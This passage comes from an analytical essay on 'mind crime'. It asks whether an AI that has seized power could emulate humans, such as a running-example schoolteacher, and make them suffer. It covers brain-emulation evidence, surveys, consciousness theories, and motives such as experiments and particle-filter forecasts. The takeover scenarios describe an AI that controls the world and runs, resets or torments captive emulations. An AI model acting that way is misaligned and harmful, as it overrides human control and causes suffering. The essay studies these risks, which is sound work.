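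They found another fault in the model's sense of smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model as first built, each of two odours activated 68% of them, mostly the same ones, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To bring the response into the normal range, the researchers had to reduce the effect of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They could recognise the fault and knew what to aim for because other scientists had measured the same cells in living flies.

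### How a holder could miss the damage

An AI that emulated the teacher could make the same mistakes, and her behaviour might not reveal them. Suppose the AI sends the output of her emulated brain through a speech network trained on recordings of her lessons. The network might turn almost any brain activity into fluent sentences in her voice, as the decoder turned a worm's activity into a fly's walk. She could answer questions politely while in pain or badly confused. Her emulated brain might also produce an alarm signal that, like the fly's, never reaches anything that could express it.

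An AI that emulated a woman only to learn whether she would take a bribe might correct the emulation until its answers about bribes were accurate, and never find out how the remaining errors affected the emulated woman.

A capable AI could inspect the brain model directly. Carboncopies Foundation proposes this for flies, arguing that a faithful emulation should reproduce the living brain's internal activity as well as its outputs. But the AI would need something to compare the emulation's activity with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and if the AI scanned the teacher after her death, it can no longer record her brain activity. Measurements from other people would reveal gross faults, like the fly's runaway response to odours, but would be less useful for finding faults in traits peculiar to her.

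Lifelike behaviour is also poor evidence that someone is there. Nobody supposes that the chimera contained a fly, and a system that talked like the teacher might contain nobody who could suffer. So a holder could also spend a long time caring for a system that feels nothing. These experiments don't show which of the two errors is more likely, because none of them tests for experience, and a fly-sized model is a poor guide to a human-sized one anyway.

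### Fish, mice and people

Brain mapping is further along than brain modelling. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which took a decade to produce. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it was the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. With maps of two flies, researchers can separate features common to flies from those of one individual. Muñoz Arias found that the male's model signalled take-off when a dark disc approached, while the female's never did, partly because the map of her left visual system is incomplete. An AI comparing emulations of two people might have the same trouble telling a difference in character from a gap in the data.

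Larval zebrafish may soon be more informative than flies. They are transparent, so researchers can film the activity of most of the brain in a living fish and map its wiring afterwards. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of both activity and wiring from the same fish. Such data would let researchers test whether a model built from an animal's wiring behaves like that animal's brain.

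The largest finished mouse brain map that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for ten times as much. In a human sample of similar size, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to around $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. An AI with automated laboratories wouldn't face the same prices, but it would need to remove most of the human checking, which Januszewski and Jain say still takes years even for a fly brain.

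Anyone can now download a record of a fly's brain wiring and run it as a simulation, but the rest of the simulation relies on assumptions. No comparable wiring record exists for mice or people.

### Preserved brains as a source of records

An AI could obtain human records from the preserved dead as well as from the living. Some people arrange for an organisation to preserve their brain or whole body after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. This is called biostasis, and it includes cryonics. Preservation organisations report several hundred patients worldwide and thousands more who have signed up, according to *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). Some providers cool the tissue with compounds that limit ice crystals, and others fix it with aldehydes, which lock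 its proteins in place. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines both methods.

McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues acknowledge in *Biostasis* (2024) that nobody can yet reverse preservation in humans. The case for preserving people anyway is that the brain's structure may retain their memories and personality. If it does, a preserved brain is an unscanned record of the person, and whoever takes control of the storage site also controls that record.

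Most people who have already died probably could not be emulated. In a survey of people who work in biostasis, most thought that 95% of a brain's synapses become untraceable between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops, even with prompt cooling. An AI's records would therefore come from the few hundred people already preserved, anyone preserved later, and people it scans itself.

Nobody has direct evidence from a revival of how much a preserved brain retains, so researchers have asked for opinions. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveys biostasis workers. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the largest survey of neuroscientists. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) covers views on artificial minds in general. The table gives the answers closest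 to the teacher's case.

| Respondents | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 312 neuroscientists, August to October 2024 | That a successfully preserved brain retains enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | Median 41% |
| The same neuroscientists | That, in theory, a structural map of one animal's brain, plus recordings from others of its species, could yield an emulation with its long-term memory behaviour | Median 40% |
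| The same neuroscientists | The same, but with detailed recordings from that individual's own brain cells | Median 62% |
| 334 US physicians, October 2025 | That a patient's brain, preserved within minutes and intact down to the synapses, keeps enough memory and personality that revival may be possible | Median 25.5% |
| 22 biostasis practitioners, April to June 2025 | That emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier | Mean 62% |
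| 67 experts on digital minds and related fields, February and March 2025 | That brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience | Median 88% |

The experts disagreed more than the medians show. The neuroscientists' estimates of the probability that a preserved brain retains memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were near the median. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the other neuroscientists, though the difference could be due to chance. Among the physicians, 47% found it implausible that preservation could allow any form of revival, and 28% found it plausible.

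The neuroscientists gave a higher figure for a brain with recordings, which matters in a takeover because an AI that held living people could record their brains at length before scanning them. A preservation company usually can't do this. If the neuroscientists are right, an AI would get better records from people taken alive than from people taken from storage.

The samples are a problem because only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, and people interested in the subject were presumably more likely to do so. The physicians came from an online panel that paid them to take part. McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more optimistic than scientists in general, because people who doubt that biostasis can work tend not to join the field. Kendziorra and McKenzie, who both have ties to preservation research, co-wrote all three surveys. The results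 could still be accurate, but independent replications would be useful.

The questions also concern success. The physicians judged whether a patient could come back with memory and personality, and the neuroscientists judged whether an emulation would remember what the original did. An emulation of a brain that has lost half of its memories may be useless as a revival but might still be able to suffer. A low estimate for revival therefore doesn't imply a low risk of harm, and a failed attempt may be worse for the person than no attempt.

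### Forecasts of when

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists in their survey when they expected the first emulations of a worm, a mouse and a human. An emulation had to respond indistinguishably from the biological brain. The median respondent was 50% confident of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse emulation by 2065 and a human emulation by 2125. For the human emulation, the median respondent was 10% confident by 2075 and 90% confident by 2200. Only about a tenth of respondents thought a human emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever existing.

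Caviola and Saad asked about a broader class, digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that they will be created at some point. The median estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

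Few participants expected the first system capable of experience to be an emulation. They gave a median of 50% to a machine-learning system coming first and 15% to a brain simulation, a category that includes emulated animals. They rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, above machine-learning systems at 70%, but expected machine learning to produce the first such system because so many people already work on it. Some also said that earlier brain simulation projects had been disappointing. The 15% is only the chance that a brain simulation comes first, so emulations could still be very likely to arrive eventually.

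Of the 67 participants, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). Caviola and Saad warn that this may reflect confidence that such AI is near rather than a firm view that digital minds must follow it. Participants also suggested that AI could speed up emulation research. If participants are right on both points, human emulation would arrive in a world that already has very capable AI, and whoever controls that AI would be well placed to control the first emulated people.

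The survey also covered the scale and welfare of digital minds. For these questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, so the answers are not forecasts about emulated humans. On that assumption, the median estimates put the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds at that of a billion humans within five years. Participants disagreed about whether those minds would fare well or badly overall, but leaned slightly towards well. Caviola and Saad also think they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

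Surveys like these can show that a fair number of informed people take emulation seriously, and where they disagree, but they can't settle whether a scan contains enough to rebuild someone. The respondents' dates are also a weak guide to what an AI could do after seizing power, because the neuroscientists weren't told to assume that superhuman AI would be doing the research when they gave a date for a human emulation. An AI that controlled the world's laboratories might take years to do what they expected to take a century. None of the four surveys included a question about how likely a misaligned takeover is to lead to human emulations, or how the AI would treat them.

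## Philosophical arguments over whether an emulated person can suffer

Even if the AI's model of the teacher's brain does exactly what her brain would have done, neuron by neuron, it doesn't follow that anyone suffers when the model runs, and nobody knows of a measurement that would settle the matter. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave philosophical reasons for their views. Some held that what is special about a brain is how it works rather than what it is made of, and that it would be parochial to think only one kind of material can feel. Others thought experience might need biological material, or found it implausible that computation could be enough.

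### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does, whatever it is made of. On a simple version, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn causes distress, distraction and attempts to escape, so a silicon system in a state with those causes and effects would be in pain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes this broad functionalism from computational functionalism, the view that mental activity is at least partly computation. Someone who thinks software could feel pain needs the computational version, which depends on extra assumptions that people can dispute separately, such as that a computer can in principle simulate a brain's physical workings.

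David Chalmers gave the best-known arguments for a view of this kind in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defends a principle of organisational invariance, under which any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, and in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, how each state depends on earlier states and inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. It does not include what the components are made of. The two systems must match in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. He proposes the principle as a law of nature in our world and accepts that a duplicate with no experiences involves no contradiction.

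### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that a duplicate of him with the same organisation, but with silicon chips for neurons, would feel something. He starts by assuming that it would feel nothing. He then imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright uniforms in front of him, a noisy crowd around him and a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace his neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. His organisation never changes, so he goes on cheering and complaining about his head.

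By assumption, experience is present at the start of this series and absent at the end. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would eliminate vivid experience, and Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like that. Otherwise it must fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a man, Joe, in the middle of the series. Joe says he sees bright red uniforms but experiences a tepid pink, and says his head is throbbing but feels only the mildest twinge. He reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the chips preserving experience, so he concludes that experience doesn't fade.

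The argument assumes that a chip could, at least in principle, do a neuron's whole job, and that experience wouldn't switch off at a single replacement. It depends most on the premise that a rational and attentive person can't be massively mistaken about their own experience. Some brain-damaged patients deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while that of Joe, the person whose neurons are replaced, isn't. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because Joe counts as unimpaired only if impairment is a matter of functional organisation, and if his introspection is failing, something is wrong with him.

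John Searle imagined a nastier version, in which the patient goes blind, tries to cry out, and hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. An emulated teacher in that position would be screaming inwardly while she chatted about her lessons. Chalmers answers that panic is a change in what someone believes and wants, which must show up in the brain's processing, and by hypothesis that processing is the same as before. I find no gap in that answer for an exact emulation, but it doesn't rule out this kind of suffering for a teacher whose speech the AI has rerouted through another program.

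*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) offers a reply for people who think consciousness requires living neurons. If someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, speck by speck, it is indeterminate for a while whether the statue is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of someone else. Similarly, if an experience is a particular pattern of *brain* activity, there may be a stage in the replacement of Joe's neurons when it is indeterminate whether he still has the original vivid experience, though he definitely doesn't have a paler one. In that case, no conscious person is mistaking a faded experience for a vivid one.

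This requires that borderline cases of consciousness exist, which many philosophers deny. It also requires that the parts of a conscious brain produce no experience by themselves. Otherwise the surgeons could replace the visual areas first and leave someone who was plainly blind and didn't know it. If both assumptions hold, Chalmers's argument doesn't refute a biological theory, but that isn't a reason to believe the theory.

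### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it leaves open whether the silicon duplicate feels the same things as the original. Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to argue that the duplicate's qualia, the felt qualities of its experience, would match the original's.

Suppose a person sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and that his brain is replaced with silicon in ten stages, a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so some pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. The silicon circuit that distinguishes that pair could be installed as a backup to the neural circuit it duplicates, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch should then make a red apple look blue to him, and flipping it back should make it look red again. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals either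 way, so he would notice no change, even while staring at the apple.

This argument depends on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a large change in their experience. The switch must also replace no more than a tenth of the brain, because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience for comparison.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that it would be absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience when the signal reaching the front of the brain is exactly the same. This is fairly persuasive for shades of colour but harder to accept for pain, because the switch would have to take someone from agony to comfort while they kept begging for the pain to stop and could think about nothing else.

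Chalmers admits that his argument has some loopholes. For instance, it doesn't quite rule out that speed alone changes how things feel, because a circuit that runs a thousand times too fast can't simply be plugged into a living brain. Someone could still run the test on a slowed-down version of the system, though, and Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to alter experience when nothing else changed. An emulated person who ran fast would therefore probably feel what she would have felt at normal speed.

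Chalmers first thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he has since reversed that judgement. One reason to agree with the reversal is that a switch between having experience and having none would be easier to miss than a switch between red and blue, since nobody is there to notice the gaps while they last. The dancing qualia argument therefore supports claims about what a conscious emulation feels better than it supports the claim that an emulation is conscious.

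Bradley and Saad, who invented Emma, use it in just this way. They call a digital system functionally connected to a human if a series of small replacements could turn one into the other while preserving fine-grained organisation. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, as long as the laws of nature permit them. Slightly condensed, their argument runs:

1. The emulation is functionally connected to a normally functioning human, and is itself a normally functioning mind.
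2. If its experiences were very different from the human's, a normally functioning mind could undergo large changes in experience without noticing.
3. It is implausible that a normally functioning mind could do that.
4. So, if the emulation is conscious, its experiences are probably similar to the human's.

Suppose neuroscientists know which patterns of brain activity accompany suffering in people. If the same patterns occur in an emulated person, and that person is conscious, they are probably suffering. Bradley and Saad's proposal for monitoring emulations relies on this inference.

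The inference has limits that matter for a captive of a careless AI. It doesn't cover minds that function abnormally, which excludes Emma's disordered early runs and any version of the teacher with a badly modelled brain chemical. It also doesn't establish functionalism in general. Bradley and Saad give the example of a person's antimatter duplicate, which would annihilate on contact with ordinary neurons, so no gradual series could connect the two. To extend the inference to software, somebody has to show that the series can continue from a head full of chips to a program on an ordinary computer.

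Chalmers uses a thought experiment to suggest how an emulation might have experiences. A tiny person replaces each neuron and does its job. These people then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the neurons' states, until one worker does everything. He argues that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, so does the experience, although it isn't the worker's. A processor updating a file of simulated neurons is in much the same position as that last worker. The next theory differs from Chalmers's view at this step.

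### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) is associated mainly with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory starts from features its proponents take every experience to have, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly the information that a system's elements generate together beyond what its parts generate separately. Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another, which can differ completely between two machines that do the same job.

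*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes four logic gates wired into a single integrated system, with a value of Φ, the measure of integration, above zero. A simple computer made of 117 gates can simulate them perfectly, but the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero because it is fully reducible to its parts. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), proponents of integrated information theory expect Φ to be low even when the system is described at the level of the program instead of the gates, because the simulated parts influence each other only through the underlying hardware, such as a processor that handles one instruction after another.

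Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer running it. Under the theory, the computer would probably count as many tiny systems, each with little integration. Even if those systems had some kind of experience, it would not be the suffering of the simulated person.

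If IIT is true, most of these fates involve no victim, as long as the AI uses conventional computers. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. An AI might build such hardware simply because it ran brain models more efficiently, and the teacher could then suffer by IIT's standard.

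*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement of neurons with chips to challenge how integrated information theory (IIT) treats simulated brains. Under IIT, experience could survive the replacement if each chip were wired as its neuron was. But if engineers then moved the chips' work onto one processor, Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, would collapse, while the person would still say that her head hurt, apparently for the same reasons. Proponents of IIT accept this because they think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, including what it reports. They reject Chalmers's assumption that a rational system's judgements about its experience must match that experience, and he would reject a theory that allowed them to differ.

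Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, question two choices in IIT. The first is to use a computer's hardware elements as the units for the calculation, when combinations of those elements might better capture the system's own organisation. The second is the exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one scale. Without the postulate, a simulation could support experience at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever happens in the computer's logic gates. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that resolving the dispute depends on how well each theory explains human consciousness, and that more sophisticated machines won't resolve it. I expect that more sophisticated emulations won't either.

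### Theories that tie feeling to life

Other critics think consciousness may depend on biology. Kanai and Ma describe one such position, biological naturalism, which they associate with the neuroscientist Anil Seth. On this view, experience may require features of living things such as metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters, or an organism's continual work of keeping itself alive. A computer can represent a falling blood-sugar level without anything in it starving.

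Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on a biological feature should say what that feature contributes. If it contributes a pattern of causes and effects, such as the loops by which a body regulates itself, then a good enough emulation could include that pattern. The body simulator in Sandberg and Bostrom's design would then help make the teacher conscious, and running her brain without a proper body might leave her feeling less, or feeling something quite unlike normal human experience. If metabolism matters for some reason that no pattern captures, no emulation on a computer can feel anything. Kanai and Ma are right that this last view needs to explain why the material matters, but the lack of an explanation so far doesn't show that the view is false.

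Another doubt is whether an emulation could be faithful at all. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) argues that no computational model could fully simulate the whole brain. Chalmers could agree and keep his principle, since it applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation. His arguments would then not apply to the teacher, because no computer could run a close enough copy of her. An AI might still run an inadequate copy, and nobody could use these arguments to work out what that copy felt.

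### Belrose's argument from copying and resetting

Taylor Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, argues in *AIs are not people* (2026) that software can never be conscious because it can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly. These are the same operations that make emulated people so vulnerable. Belrose contrasts computers, which are built to be controllable and predictable, with organisms, which form themselves, learn and forget irreversibly, and have no backup. Belrose's objection applies to any AI that has a program, even if it can rewrite that program.

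Belrose's essay is about AI in general, and its argument is most plausible for a chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation. It fits the teacher less well, because a backup on another disk doesn't affect any step of the computation while an instance of her is running. Belrose can answer that the mere possibility of copying is what counts. But then a future device that could restore a living brain to yesterday's state would seem to show that the brain's owner had never been conscious. Such a device may be impossible, but it would be strange if whether someone can feel a headache depended on that.

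Belrose also appeals to history, which distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery and a real perception from a hallucination. Organisms grow, while engineers impose designs on computers from above. Chalmers's dancing argument can't rule out a role for history, because nobody can switch a circuit's past on and off. He still finds it implausible that the distant past should affect present experience except through present structure. An emulated person also has a mixed history, since engineers made the hardware but the pattern running on it grew in a womb and then through decades of ordinary life. And the hallucination example supports the opposing view, because a hallucinated pain hurts even though it misrepresents the body.

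### What a report of pain is worth

Sandberg told Live Science that finding out whether an emulated person can suffer may require building one and asking it whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. He thought this would start to provide philosophically relevant information.

A faithful emulation says whatever the original would have said, so its reports are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. One of the biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues noted that an emulated enthusiast for uploading would still express enthusiasm, while an emulated person with philosophical reservations would express discomfort on learning what they were running on. If the teacher believed she was conscious before the scan, her emulation will insist that it is conscious, as both Chalmers and Tononi would predict. Chalmers similarly says there is no point in carrying out his own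 switching experiment, because everyone knows what the subject would report.

The emulated teacher's reports are more useful for telling one state from another. When she says that her tooth hurts, the complaint comes from a model of the process that produced such complaints in her brain, not from training to repeat a phrase. So if emulations are conscious at all, her complaint is about as good evidence of pain as it would have been when she was alive. Someone who is 70% confident that emulations can feel should be nearly 70% confident that she is hurting.

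This reasoning gets weaker as the model gets coarser. Kanai and Ma show why with a system of just two bits, x and y, that receives an input bit u:

xₜ₊₁ = yₜ,  yₜ₊₁ = xₜ ⊕ uₜ.

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and the system's output at each moment is x. An engineer can build the system with a pair of registers that update each other, or with a table that stores the right output for every possible series of inputs. The two versions are indistinguishable from outside. But if the engineer sets y to 1 in the register version, everything that follows changes according to the system's rules, while the table contains no y to set. A recording of a single run matches the register version even less, since it would show the same outputs whatever the input.

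A simulated person might resemble any of these. If the teacher wrote in her letters that she was ashamed and frightened, a network trained on them may reproduce such statements in similar circumstances without having any state that plays the role shame or fear played in her. It could also have unpleasant states of its own that its training gave it no words to describe.

Other models fall in between, reproducing some of her inner workings, such as her memory and the way she weighs a decision, but not her neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* identifies at least five varieties of functionalism, which differ over the level of organisation that matters for consciousness. A model of the teacher's deliberation might count as conscious under some of them but not others. Bradley and Saad consider loosening their test to admit coarser matches, but warn that a loose enough standard would connect humans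 to laptops. They leave open how coarse a match can be before the dancing argument stops working. An AI that used rough models to predict people might therefore create beings that suffer, or only models that act as if they do, and philosophers have less basis for judging these cases than for judging full emulations.

### Sandberg's precaution, and the cost of being wrong

Sandberg thinks people can decide how to treat emulations without first settling whether they can suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. He explained in an interview that people should assume an emulated animal might well be as sentient as the real one, and avoid causing it pain. He was firmer about emulated humans, saying that even those who doubt that emulated people feel anything or deserve rights should treat them well, because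 "it is better to assume they do".

The case for treating emulations as if they can feel is easy to see when the choice is whether to hurt one. A researcher who is gentle with an unfeeling emulation loses some time and perhaps an experiment, while a researcher who uses a feeling one as a tool may put a person through agony with no way to leave or call for help. Even if the chance that emulations feel were only 10%, few people would accept that risk for a living patient.

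Wrongly attributing consciousness to digital minds can also do serious harm. Belrose fears that if people treat AIs as having feelings and rights, easily copied minds will outnumber humans and eventually replace them. The essay quotes Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who argue that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* calls it a travesty to hand the future to entities that feel nothing, and recommends designing AI to be as clearly non-conscious as possible. That advice is hard to apply to emulations, because their makers set out to copy the workings of a conscious brain.

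If an AI that was taking over offered to upload everyone instead of killing them, people who were sure that emulations feel might see the offer as merciful. But if integrated information theory (IIT) or a strict biological theory is true, everyone who accepted would die. Their emulations would feel nothing, however cheerful they sounded, and so couldn't suffer even if they were confined indefinitely. A cautious person can guard against being wrong either way by refusing to torture emulations and refusing to count uploading as survival. Sandberg's rule doesn't require anyone to give emulations the vote or prefer them to living people.

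This rule is for people with a conscience, and an AI that has seized power and doesn't care about suffering has no reason to follow it, however persuasive the philosophy. Before a takeover, the arguments matter mainly to those deciding how much effort to put into preventing one that ends with humans kept as emulations.

### Whether she is the same person

Whether an emulation can suffer is a separate question from whether the original person survived the scan, but people often confuse the two. Someone who thinks the teacher died in the scanner may conclude that nothing further can happen to her, so what the AI does to "a mere copy" is of no concern. But if she died and the emulation is conscious, a new person woke up with her memories, believing herself to be a schoolteacher, and that person can be in pain.

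Kanai and Ma's argument is about whether a system has the organisation on which consciousness might depend, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that personal identity survives uploading or copying. Chalmers's argument doesn't show this either. He limits each swap to a tenth of the brain so that one person is present to notice a change, but his conclusion is about what the fully silicon system feels. It would hold even if the original person had ceased to exist partway through the swaps.

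Whether a copy of the teacher is the same person as her is a separate question from whether it suffers. If the AI starts two instances of her and torments both, they can't both be numerically the same person as her on the usual understanding of identity, because they are not the same as each other. Philosophers can argue about whether one of them is the teacher or neither is, but both would be hurt either way. Whether two exactly identical runs contain twice the suffering is a further question.

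Identity still affects whether the teacher has died, which matters for Greenblatt's death counts, and whether she has a selfish reason to dread what comes after the scan. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the prospect of running on a system controlled by someone without your interests in mind may be more worrying if you think the emulation would be you. A person who thinks otherwise can dread it on the emulation's behalf, as they might for a child. The question of suffering also arises for a simulated person whom the AI has invented, even though there is no original whose survival could be in question.

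## Arguments that an AI would run people to study, predict or threaten, and tests of them

The emulated teacher can suffer only if something runs her, and an AI with no use for her has no reason to run her. An AI might run people because it cares about them or hopes to trade them. It might also want to study them, predict what they will do, or threaten someone who doesn't want them hurt. An AI that has already taken power has less need of people for these last three purposes than one still fighting for it. Researchers can partly test the prediction argument, because they now build language models that imitate particular living people.

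### Experiments inside a computer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example of mind crime in which an AI runs conscious simulations of people to study human psychology and sociology, then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor explain that an AI may run such simulations without being cruel, because they further its goals and those goals give suffering no weight.

None of this has to affect anything outside the computer. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, lists mind crime among failures that involve human extinction. One member objected because mind crime doesn't stop living people from going about their lives. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat the lack of outward signs as part of the problem, because someone could imprison, mistreat and copy digital minds inside a single computer without anyone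 else seeing it.

Suppose the AI wants to know whether fear makes people more willing to inform on their friends. It could start two copies of the teacher from the same state, saved one morning, then frighten one, leave the other alone, and ask both the same question. A human psychologist can't do this, because anyone who goes through one condition remembers it during the other.

Resets also reduce the number of runs a study needs. A study that compares two separate groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold. Here d is the average difference between the groups divided by the spread among individuals. A small effect of d = 0.2 takes 400 people per group, or 800 runs. If the same people go through both conditions, the study needs about 16(1 − ρ)/d² people in total, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results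 in the two conditions. With ρ = 0.9, that is 40 people run twice, or 80 runs.

Large human studies are of a similar size. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) chose to repeat five social science experiments for which an outside replication project had specified 1,000 participants. So answering one question about people takes between dozens of runs and about a thousand. Extra runs soon stop being worthwhile, because halving the remaining error takes four times as many runs. Experiments like these would reach the scale of a suffering risk only if the AI had an enormous number of separate questions.

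An AI would probably have much less reason to study people after a takeover. While it still has to win over officials or outwit an army, it has good reason to study how people respond to bribes and threats. Once nobody can resist it, most of human psychology is of no practical use to it. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might re-run the evolution of life on Earth to learn how often intelligence arises and whether to expect other civilisations. Most of the victims of those simulations would be animals. Human records might still interest such an AI, because humans could be the only other intelligent species it had encountered, and it might want to know how a different one would negotiate or fight.

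A member of the reading group suggested that an AI might also treat simulated people badly to work out how to treat real people well. Even a mildly kind AI might do this. For example, before moving the survivors into a habitat, it might test a hundred designs on instances of the teacher, and some of those instances would be miserable. The AI would no longer need these tests once it settled on a design.

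Another member thought this kind of harm might be temporary, because an AI with good values would stop once it had matured enough to see that its values forbade it. A misaligned AI might never reach that point, and would then stop only when the results were no longer worth the computing power. Experimentation is therefore a plausible reason for an AI to run some people for a while, but a poor reason to run vast numbers of them indefinitely.

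### Forecasts that may contain people

In Bostrom's scenario the AI simulates people deliberately, but it might also create them without trying to. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an introductory article on a reference website about AI alignment, explains how by comparing models of people to models of airplanes. A rough model of an airplane might contain only its shape, mass and engine power, while a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. As the predictions become more detailed, the computation increasingly resembles a simulated flight. Similarly, the model that best predicts a man called Fred might work enough like Fred's mind to be conscious, and it could then suffer even if it weren't Fred, or even human.

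Some existing algorithms already make predictions by running many versions of a system, and Arbital gives particle filters as an example. Suppose the teacher is still free and the AI wants to know whether she would take a bribe. A particle filter would start with perhaps 10,000 versions of her, which differ in whatever the AI doesn't know, such as how worried she is about money. The program runs each version forward by a day. Then it observes what the real teacher did, and updates the weight it gives to each version:

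wᵢ(t) ∝ wᵢ(t−1) × p(yₜ | xᵢ(t)).

Here xᵢ(t) is the state of version i, yₜ is the observation, and p is the probability of that observation if version i is correct. If the real teacher cancels a holiday, versions with money troubles gain weight and carefree ones lose it. The program deletes versions with very little weight, copies those with a lot, varies the copies slightly and repeats the process. If the versions that would take the bribe hold 30% of the weight, the forecast is 30%.

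If each version is detailed enough to feel anything, forecasting this way causes suffering even if the teacher turns out to be perfectly happy, because the program has to include versions of her who are desperate or grieving in case she is. Most versions exist only until the next observation counts against them. Greater precision also takes more versions. If a forecast is made by counting N equally weighted, independent versions, its error is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the probability being estimated. Estimating a 30% chance to within one percentage point takes about 2,100 versions, and to within a tenth of a point takes 210,000. As Arbital points out, nothing limits an AI to one model per living person.

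The same article replies that an AI advanced enough to model human minds in detail would usually also be able to avoid running them by brute force. It could work with a probability distribution over a person's possible states without considering any one exact human. For comparison, a program can find the chance of getting more than 60 heads in 100 coin tosses by simulating the tosses a million times and counting how often that happens, or by using a formula that involves no tossing. Likewise, the AI might calculate how often people with the teacher's history take bribes without simulating anyone being tempted.

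But the harm doesn't require an exact model of a human. Arbital adds that an efficient model of a whole range of possible people might still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. The AI could summarise some parts of the mind statistically and still have to compute the rest in detail. For instance, it might not need to simulate the teacher's eyesight, but it might find no shortcut for predicting how she weighs shame against her need for money. Whether such a partial mind could suffer depends on which level of organisation matters for consciousness, which is unknown.

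The disagreement is therefore partly about whether human deliberation has shortcuts. The coin formula works because the tosses are independent, whereas each of the teacher's thoughts depends on the ones before it. But the AI needs only her decision, and many trains of thought lead to the same decision. A shortcut seems likely for a yes-or-no question about a bribe, but less likely for a question such as what she would write in her diary after a year of hiding.

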